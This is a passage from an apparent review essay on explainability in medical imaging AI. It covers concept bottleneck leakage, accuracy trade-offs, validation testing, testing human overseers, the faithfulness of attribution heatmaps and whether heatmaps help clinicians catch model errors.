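The second half of a concept bottleneck often receives scores such as 0.63 instead of a plain yes or no. These scores can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name, a problem known as concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

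$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the label $y$, $c$ stands for the yes-or-no concepts and $\hat c$ for the scores. The result is how much the scores reveal about the label beyond what the yes-or-no answers already reveal.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score the two concepts "is 4" and "is 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores reflected how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5, which revealed something about its shape.

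In another test, the label depended on three features, but the model had named concepts for only two. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two features reached an AUC of 0.875. The concept bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third feature.

Similarly, a pneumonia detector's score for "cloudy patch" might also reflect which hospital took the X-ray, the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. A radiologist would see a sensible medical term and have no reason to suspect the shortcut.

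The obvious fix is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, which made the labels meaningless. A model that used continuous scores still classified 65.3% of photos correctly among 100 categories, where guessing would give 1%. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts fell to 1%, as they should when the labels carry no information.

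This restriction often lowers accuracy because it discards information. With correct labels, Park's ordinary yes-or-no model reached 62.0% and the leaky one 64.8%. A new design that accounts for which concepts tend to occur together reached 65.5% without leaking in the shuffling test. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even yes-or-no concepts can carry information beyond their named meaning when a model has enough of them.

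*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. Users could still improve its answers by correcting concepts if its training had rewarded right answers after such corrections. The two models also gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts.

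This is a good reason to accept some leakage when accuracy and the ability to make corrections matter most. But if we accept leakage, we can no longer claim that the explanation is the computation. A list of 22 concepts that omits 500 other inputs is incomplete, and Rudin makes the same complaint about heatmaps. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but still considers it useful.

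### Who labels the concepts

Training a concept bottleneck normally requires labeling every concept in every training image. The knee X-rays came with these labels, but *DDxBasis* (2026) notes that such labels are scarce in medicine. The extra work can be partly offset by needing fewer training images. Koh and colleagues found that a concept bottleneck trained on a quarter of the knee data performed about as well as a standard network trained on all of it.

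Label-free methods use a model trained on images and text to estimate which concepts are present. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses this approach to add a concept layer to existing models for ultrasound and chest X-rays. The concept scores are only as reliable as the model that supplied them, and the leaky model in Park's shuffling test was of this type. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) adds that the concepts such models learn often have no clear clinical basis. Having experts define the findings addresses this, but it takes up the expert time that label-free methods were meant to save.

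### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She reasons that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a larger group of such models is more likely to include one that people can read. Her strongest examples use tables of meaningful data, such as age and past arrests. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

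Early accuracy results were mixed. ProtoPNet's accuracy at identifying birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below a standard model's to 2.9 points above it, depending on the underlying network. Koh and colleagues' best concept bottleneck model had a slightly smaller error than the standard network on knee X-rays (0.418 against 0.441), but it misidentified more birds (19.9% against 17.5%).

For medical images, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, provide a detailed comparison. They trained a version of BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, including its earliest stage. Its training favoured heatmaps with few highlighted patches. They compared it with ResNet-50, a standard network, on 6,956 images:

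| Measure | BagNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| AUC | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| Diseased images detected | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| Healthy images cleared | 97.7% | 96.7% |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the two models comparable, which is fair for overall accuracy. But of the 1,838 images that showed disease, BagNet missed about 100 more than ResNet-50 did. It also raised about 50 fewer false alarms. A different threshold would change that balance, but BagNet's AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was also lower. On ten datasets from other sources, BagNet had the higher AUC on four and ResNet-50 on six.

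About 94% of the regions BagNet highlighted contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for Guided Backpropagation applied to ResNet-50. BagNet suits early retinopathy because the disease causes small, scattered lesions, but Djoumessi and colleagues warn that its explanations may be poor when lesions cover large parts of the retina. They also consider prototype networks difficult to use for diseases with many small lesions.

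Less is known about how much accuracy is lost with large pretrained models, which developers train on huge image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) converted two such models for CT scans into models that predict whether a lung nodule is cancerous from its size and from features defined by radiologists. These scored higher than models using only the original networks' internal numbers, but the comparison favoured them because the opaque models did not receive nodule size as a separate input. The converted models scored only about as well as nodule size alone, so the radiologists' features made the predictions easier to read without making them much more accurate.

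Espinosa Zarlenga reports that label-free concept models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks on everyday photos. Park's figures of 62.0% to 65.5% compare concept models only with one another, so they do not show how much more accurate an opaque model would have been.

Accuracy is not the only consideration, since Ud Din and colleagues found several studies that linked examples and concepts to better results for clinicians. But accuracy matters for two rules that Rudin proposes for some high-stakes decisions, neither of which is in the AI Act. The stricter rule would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

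In the retinopathy comparison, the stricter rule would probably still allow ResNet-50, because its AUC was higher. Under the weaker rule, a hospital would get both sets of figures and could judge whether doctors who check the regions BagNet highlights would find enough of the additional missed cases to justify choosing BagNet.

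## The case for testing instead of explaining

A hospital choosing between BagNet and ResNet-50 would want to know how often each one misses disease. Some researchers think measuring this protects patients better than explanations do. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this case in 2021 in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*.

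According to MIT News, they argue that explanation methods can describe in broad terms how a system works, but that the methods' explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. A 2022 study of medical heatmaps reached a similar conclusion, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

People also tend to read heatmaps charitably. If a heatmap highlights a part of the lung where a radiologist sees a cloudy patch, she may assume that the network responded to the patch, although the map shows only the location. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for doctors' mistaken feeling that they understand the model better.

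The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they were shown a model's formula than when they weren't. The participants were estimating apartment prices, so radiologists might behave differently. But the model was readable by design, so the result should concern Rudin's side as well as defenders of heatmaps.

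Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that safety has to come from rigorous validation, which means measuring how well a model performs on patients it was not trained on. Medical AI rarely goes through anything as strict as the approval process for prescription drugs, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What's Wrong with "Explainable A.I."* Ghassemi still wants some transparency because she thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

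This argument is about current explanation methods, and better ones could weaken it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* agrees that existing methods are unreliable, but argues that researchers should define what an explanation is and which properties it must have. For now, there is little evidence that explanations benefit patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found few prospective studies of whether they reduce errors or improve treatment.

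### The comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models to drugs. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it stabilises mood, because the evidence shows that it does. London thinks doctors can likewise accept an opaque model if the evidence shows that it works.

London adds that a convincing explanation can be harmful. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials proved the theory wrong. He also warns that giving up accuracy for a model people can understand may lead to avoidable illness and death.

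Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on this dispute in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They mostly side with London, noting that doctors leave at least one symptom unexplained in up to two-thirds of patients and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. The first figure shows that doctors often have to manage without explanations. The second is an odd argument for testing, because those recommendations also lack trial evidence.

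Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explanations can never improve the best available accuracy. If $E$ is the set of explainable models, $M$ the set of all models and $A(m)$ the accuracy of model $m$, then

$$\max_{m\in E}A(m)\le\max_{m\in M}A(m)$$

because every model in $E$ is also in $M$. This is correct, but developers never find the best possible model. Rudin's claim is about the models that teams actually build, and only direct comparisons, like the one on retinopathy, can test it.

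Critics quoted in the review object that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not. One model for diabetic retinopathy outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital. This is a good reason to test models more rather than approve them after a single trial, since trying the model on local images exposed the problem.

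### What regulators would demand

Supporters of this view would require tests at hospitals that contributed no training data. They would also require separate results for different groups of patients, because an overall detection rate is a weighted average:

$$D=\sum_g w_g d_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of cases that belong to group $g$, and $d_g$ is the proportion of those cases that the software catches.

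Suppose a company tests its software on 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. Like the classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, it relies partly on chest drains:

| Patients | Number | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain in place | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Not yet treated | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

The software catches 88% of collapsed lungs overall, but untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, make up a fifth of the cases and two thirds of the misses. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would catch only 60%. The label "collapsed lung" does not record who had a drain, so someone would have to go back through the images to find out. The AI Act requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate".

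Regulators would also want companies to state how uncertain their results are. If software catches a proportion $p$ of $n$ patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 200 untreated patients, this gives an interval of 53% to 67%. If the company had tested the software on only 20 such patients and it had caught 12, the interval would be 39% to 81%, so the software might miss anywhere from about one in five untreated patients to about three in five.

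Doctors also need to know how far to trust an individual score. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given an 80% probability of disease, about 80% have it. A model that is well calibrated in a hospital where pneumonia is common can give probabilities that are far too high in one where it is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, favours explicit uncertainty estimates over persuasive post hoc explanations, which may increase trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

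Testing would have to continue after release, because scanners and patients change. Gaube and colleagues list warning signs that overseers can monitor, such as an unexpected change in the distribution of outputs. If software that normally flags 8% of X-rays starts flagging 15% after a hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital should investigate without waiting for final diagnoses.

### Testing the overseer

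Where a person makes the final decision, testing the software alone is not enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

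Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do their job, before adopting it. The public would review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

A hospital could test its radiologists on 200 old scans, 40 of which the software had misread. Suppose they correct 24 of those errors but wrongly override 16 of the 160 correct outputs. Errors fall only from 40 to 32. A hospital that counted just the corrections would greatly overestimate the value of the radiologists' oversight. The test might still overstate their performance, because errors are usually rarer in practice and people pay less attention when they seldom find one.

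A police force could run a similar test by searching its database for volunteers who are not in it. The search would still return candidates, so the force could count how often officers wrongly pick one.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such experiments with checklists. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but a hospital could tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes.

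Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Cost is a more serious objection to testing for a small police force than for a company that sells one scan reader to hundreds of hospitals. The FDA already expects reader studies for some of these medical products.

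Green's argument is also a problem for Blackman and Veerapen, who accept unexplained models largely because a clinician makes the final decision. Yet they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. If so, a hospital needs to test the clinician and the software together before relying on the clinician's judgment as a safeguard.

### When the test shares the shortcut

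A test cannot expose a shortcut that works equally well on the test images, which is why nobody noticed the horse classifier's shortcut. Using images from other hospitals helps only if the shortcut fails there. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so the software in the example could score 88% at many other hospitals too.

Separate results for patients without drains would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of making that comparison. A heatmap that highlights the drain might suggest it, as might a doctor looking through the images. Testing can then confirm the suspicion. This is a strong reason for developers to use explanations as well as tests, even if no explanation is reliable enough to justify an individual diagnosis.

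Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working well in new settings or prevent clinicians from making good decisions with the model.

### What an average leaves out

A radiologist cannot tell from a detection rate of 88% whether her patient is among the 12% whom the software misses. Some of London's critics argue that the comparison with lithium fails here. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to that choice, and can reconsider if the trials included few similar patients. With an opaque model, the doctor does not know which facts affected the output.

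Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data without needing an explanation of the output. This works for age or ethnicity but less well for images, where the important difference may be a scanner setting or a wire on the chest that no description of the training data includes.

Ghassemi and her co-authors also argue that clinicians don't need explanations, however much they know. A clinician with other evidence can weigh the model's output against it, while one with no other evidence cannot judge whether an explanation makes sense. But many clinicians are somewhere in between. A radiologist may be unsure whether a shadow is pneumonia and still know that a metal token in the corner is not. A faithful heatmap would help her, but Ghassemi's team doubts that current methods can provide one reliably. Testing therefore leaves a gap that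 today's explanations may not fill.

### Reasons for the person affected

Suppose a hospital refuses a patient an intensive-care bed, partly because of a model's assessment of her scan. If the hospital tells her only that the model is right 94% of the time, she has no way to argue that her case is one of the other 6%. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Patients can challenge a decision only if they know the reasons for it, and accuracy figures do not show whether those reasons were proper.

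The law already reflects part of this argument for fully automated decisions. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", so an error rate alone would not be enough.

Blackman and Veerapen agree that fairness rules out opaque models that decide on their own. If a doctor makes the decision, they think the doctor can give reasons that the patient can challenge. This is convincing when the doctor has enough reasons for the decision apart from the model's score. If the score was decisive, the doctor's explanation leaves out the part the patient most needs to dispute.

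Error rates can still help someone contest a decision. Robert Dillon's lawyers could use figures on how often two different people score 93 when the footage is grainy, which might show that the match was weak evidence. But neither those figures nor an explanation of the model would show why police went ahead with the arrest. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability fail to serve patients' interests. To contest a decision, people need to know the decision-maker's reasons, including how much weight they gave the system's output.

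## Does a heatmap show what the model used?

A radiologist can use a heatmap to spot a shortcut only if the heatmap is faithful, and nobody has a known correct heatmap to compare it with. Researchers therefore test attribution methods indirectly. They randomise the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's score falls, or train a network to rely on a chosen shortcut and see whether the heatmap highlights it.

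### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation still outlined a junco after they randomised the network's weights, erasing everything it had learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new digits it did no better than guessing. Heatmaps for such a network should look quite different from those for a properly trained one. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

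Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its scores can be positive or negative, and randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs almost immediately. The sizes of the scores changed much less, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's change in brightness, which keeps the original picture visible in the heatmap. If a product displayed only the sizes, a doctor might not notice anything wrong with a heatmap from a randomised network.

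The same method can fail in one experiment and pass in another. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which randomised the weights of networks trained on chest X-rays. A method passed if its heatmaps before and after randomisation resembled each other less than heatmaps of two different X-rays usually do. By that standard, five of the eight methods tested failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed on X-rays of pneumonia.

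Part of the reason may be the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit. Similar heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network could then both be correct. They built tasks with two objects instead. In one, each image combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. However, the trained network was right only about 77% of the time, so it may not always have used the object the researchers intended.

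*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can also score well on the test because its heatmaps are noisy. Researchers often compare heatmaps using SSIM, a measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with nothing in common. A method that produced random speckles would get an excellent result, because any two of its heatmaps would have an SSIM close to 0. Plain gradients look speckled too, which helps explain why they do well.

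Binder and colleagues add that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap would leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In a different test, they replaced highlighted areas with a blurred copy of the image. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test.

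These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But the argument about lower layers does not justify a heatmap that stays the same when every layer is random, as the junco's heatmap did.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but they now take more care over how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that detects crop diseases and compared how the heatmaps ranked the pixels before and after randomisation. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Randomising the final classifying layer lowered Grad-CAM's correlation to 0.39, and randomising the whole network lowered it to 0.18.

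The results were worse for SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its correlation was still 0.81 after the training was removed from the classifier and the last block of layers before it. Much of the SmoothGrad heatmap therefore came from simple structure in the photo, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

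Many medical studies check whether a heatmap highlights the disease, which is easier than checking whether it shows what the model used. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same X-rays independently to show how well a human expert would do. The researchers counted a heatmap as a hit if its brightest pixel lay inside the outline.

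Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUC 0.969), but the heatmap's brightest pixel lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

These figures measure whether a heatmap highlights the right location, not whether it shows what the network used. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain and count as a miss, but one that always highlighted the top of the lung, whatever the network used, might score well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily tell whether the network or the attribution method caused a poor result.

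A heatmap that marks the right location proves little about what the model used. Arun and colleagues averaged all the boxes that doctors had drawn around pneumonia in the training and validation images and used the result as the overlay for every patient. This overlay scored 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match with the doctors' boxes, and beat seven of the eight attribution methods, even though it contained no information about how a network read a particular X-ray.

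A network trained specifically to locate pneumonia scored 0.596, higher than any of the heatmaps. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend using such a network to locate the disease.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the areas it ranks highest should lower the model's score quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked areas should hardly matter. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) turns this into a single number. The test divides a photo into 196 patches and blacks them out one by one, first in one order and then in the other:

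$$F=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

Here $A_{\text{least}}$ is the average score when the least important patches are removed first, and $A_{\text{most}}$ is the average when the most important are removed first. A heatmap that ranked patches at random would get about 0. On everyday photos, the paper's own method, BiCAM, got 0.548 − 0.165, or about 0.38, while attention rollout, an older method, got 0.27.

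Researchers also run the test in reverse. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, the insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the score should rise quickly.

The weakness of both tests is that they feed the network images unlike its training data. When a photo is full of black squares, the score may fall because the image is odd and not because the network has lost information it needs. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a puzzling result of this kind on chest X-rays. The test kept different fractions of each X-ray, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and recorded the network's score. Keeping random parts gave 0.683, better than the 0.594 for Grad-CAM. A variant of Integrated Gradients did best, with 0.735.

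The paper urges caution with this measure, partly because Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked more focused. That is a weak reason, because a heatmap can look plausible without showing what the network used. A better reason is that random fragments may give the network a rough view of the whole chest, while Grad-CAM keeps one compact area. But Grad-CAM may also have highlighted the wrong area, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

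Overseers most need a faithful heatmap when the model is wrong. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared heatmaps for right and wrong answers from models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, the paper's own method scored 0.603 on an insertion test when the answer was right and 0.591 when it was wrong. By this measure, its heatmaps were almost as faithful for wrong answers as for right ones.

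### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can be more certain of what a network uses if they choose in advance the feature it will learn. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort X-rays of hands by bone age. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and checked that the answer changed to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other versions of the experiment used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

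When an X-ray contained the tag, all four attribution methods tended to highlight it. The structural similarity (SSIM) between their heatmaps and an ideal one that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. Guided Backpropagation scored highest, although it had failed the randomisation tests in 2018.

However, networks that ignored the tag also produced heatmaps that highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

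Shortcuts are even harder to detect when nobody suspects them. A developer who inspects only X-rays without the tag will never see it highlighted. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Participants who had not been told about shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps raised some doubt but not enough for people to reject it. Participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts also gave it a median of 3 with SmoothGrad.

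*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This can show that the heatmaps contain useful information, but a hospital that buys one product has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

Heatmaps did expose an unsuspected shortcut in the horse photos, a source tag, but about a fifth of those photos had the tag, so the researchers were likely to come across it.

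### What the scores cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot reliably predict how a model would respond to a small change in the image. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the total change in output from a baseline, and the method must be linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

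Suppose a network's pneumonia score depends only on the brightness $x$ of a hospital tag. The baseline is $x=0$ and the patient's X-ray has $x=1$. Two different networks compute

$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=4x-3x^2$$

Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. But $f$ is still rising at $x=1$, while $g$ has already peaked at about 1.33 and is falling. (These are scores before conversion to a probability, so they can exceed 1.) With only one input, Integrated Gradients has to assign the entire change to it:

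$$\int_0^1 f'(x)\,dx=f(1)-f(0)=1\qquad\int_0^1 g'(x)\,dx=g(1)-g(0)=1$$

The two explanations are identical, yet brightening the tag by 10% would raise $f$'s score to 1.1 and lower $g$'s to 0.77. The plain gradient would distinguish the two networks, because it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$.

Conversely, Integrated Gradients can give different scores to two networks that behave identically near the patient's X-ray, because they behave differently near the baseline, far from that X-ray.

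The general theorem concerns anyone who uses a feature's score to decide between two possibilities, such as whether or not the network responds to small changes in the tag. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a network that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, each in the worst case. For networks flexible enough to compute functions like the ones above,

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

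A rule that always flags at least 80% of the networks that respond therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of those that do not, which is no better than flagging 80% of networks at random.

This limits what these methods can guarantee, but individual heatmaps may still be right. The limit does not apply to Grad-CAM, whose scores do not add up in this way, or to the plain gradient, which is accurate for small enough changes. Training might also make the worst cases less likely in real networks.

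Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on three collections of small images. They tested whether a pixel's score predicted whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The experiment is less relevant to doctors, who look at regions rather than single pixels, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

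*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions. It also has a positive result for methods that score features in groups, so some of the difficulty may come from scoring each feature separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: changing the feature in question and running the model again. Developers can only do this for a feature they already suspect. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs could reveal whether a network responds to it. This would catch more than 90% of the networks that do and raise no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly.

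### Heatmaps that change or disagree

Someone can alter a heatmap on purpose without visibly altering the image. In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by Ghorbani, Kindermans and their co-authors that manipulated explanations. One kind of attack searches for tiny changes to the pixels that move the heatmap but leave the model's answer the same. This is possible because a function's slope can change greatly while its value hardly changes. Take

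$$h(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The slope is 11 at $x=0$ and about 0 at $x=0.00167$, although the output rises by only 0.012 between the two points. A plain gradient heatmap would be bright at the first point and dark at the second. Both heatmaps would show the slope accurately, but a radiologist would take the dark one to mean that the area had stopped mattering. A dishonest vendor could use such changes to make the heatmaps in a demonstration look reassuring.

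Retraining can also change a heatmap. Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to detect collapsed lungs and compared their heatmaps using SSIM. The similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the heatmap method, with SmoothGrad lowest and XRAI highest. The two networks may have relied on different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Still, an update could change the heatmaps a hospital sees without changing the software's accuracy.

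Different methods can produce different heatmaps for a single prediction. For one retinal scan in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow area near the bottom, while Grad-CAM's heatmap was more spread out. This difference doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, because they measure different things.

A radiologist usually sees only one heatmap and may not know what it measures. If a manufacturer tries several methods and keeps the one whose heatmaps look most plausible, those heatmaps may still not show what the model used.

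### Vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use a calculation called attention to combine information from different patches at each layer. By the last layer, a patch's position can be a poor guide to where its information came from, which is a problem for Grad-CAM.

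Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks using 1,000 everyday photos. Grad-CAM's results varied widely:

| Network | Brightest pixel inside a box around the object | Share of the heatmap on the object itself | Instability after tiny changes to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% | 0.27 |
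| ViT-B/16 (original transformer design) | 93% | 56% | 1.94 |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 100% | 51% | 0.20 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (simplified attention) | 55% | 27% | 1.70 |
| Random heatmap | About 60% | 18% | Not applicable |

The boxes are so large that a random pixel lands inside about 60% of the time, which makes Swin-B's perfect score less impressive. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than picking a pixel at random. Across the eight networks, the correlation between the rankings of the methods averaged only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method that locates objects well on one network may therefore do badly on another.

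Stability did not guarantee quality either. Attention rollout, which traces how strongly patches influence one another, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its brightest pixel landed in the box only 64% of the time. The benchmark's faithfulness measure, which compares pixel scores with changes in the output, hardly distinguished good methods from bad ones.

The results of randomisation tests on transformers depend just as much on the measure used. *qZACH-ViT* describes a medical transformer with a built-in heatmap. After the researchers randomised all the model's weights, the new heatmap scored 0.963 for similarity to the old one on a common measure where 1 means the same pattern. But only 10.9% of the brightest patches were the same, when chance would give 10%. The first figure suggests that the heatmap hardly depends on the model's weights, while the second suggests that it depends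 on them almost completely.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that heatmaps from larger models were not consistently better at locating objects. Designing a transformer to be interpretable may help more than making it larger. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of a network built to be interpretable patch by patch changed a great deal when its weights were randomised, as they should if they reflect what the network learned.

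As of late 2026, no attribution method has proved faithful on every test and every kind of network. Some do well on particular tasks, such as highlighting a visible tag that the network is known to use. A manufacturer that relies on Grad-CAM therefore needs to test the method on its own network, and to repeat the tests if it switches from a convolutional network to a transformer.

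## Do heatmaps help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

Even a faithful heatmap protects patients only if clinicians read it correctly and act on it. To test whether they do, researchers need to compare clinicians who see the AI's answer and a heatmap with clinicians who see only the answer, and to score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. Few studies do both. Many compare a complete tool with no AI at all, or report one accuracy figure for all cases.

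### How an average can hide missed errors

Suppose clinicians read 100 scans with the help of software that is right about 90 of them:

| What clinicians see | Correct when the software is right (90 scans) | Correct when it is wrong (10 scans) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's answer | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| The answer and a heatmap | 86 | 3 | 89 |

A study that reported only the last column would credit heatmaps with a gain of two percentage points. But clinicians who saw them caught three of the software's ten mistakes instead of six. The overall change in accuracy is a weighted average:

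$$\Delta A=p\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

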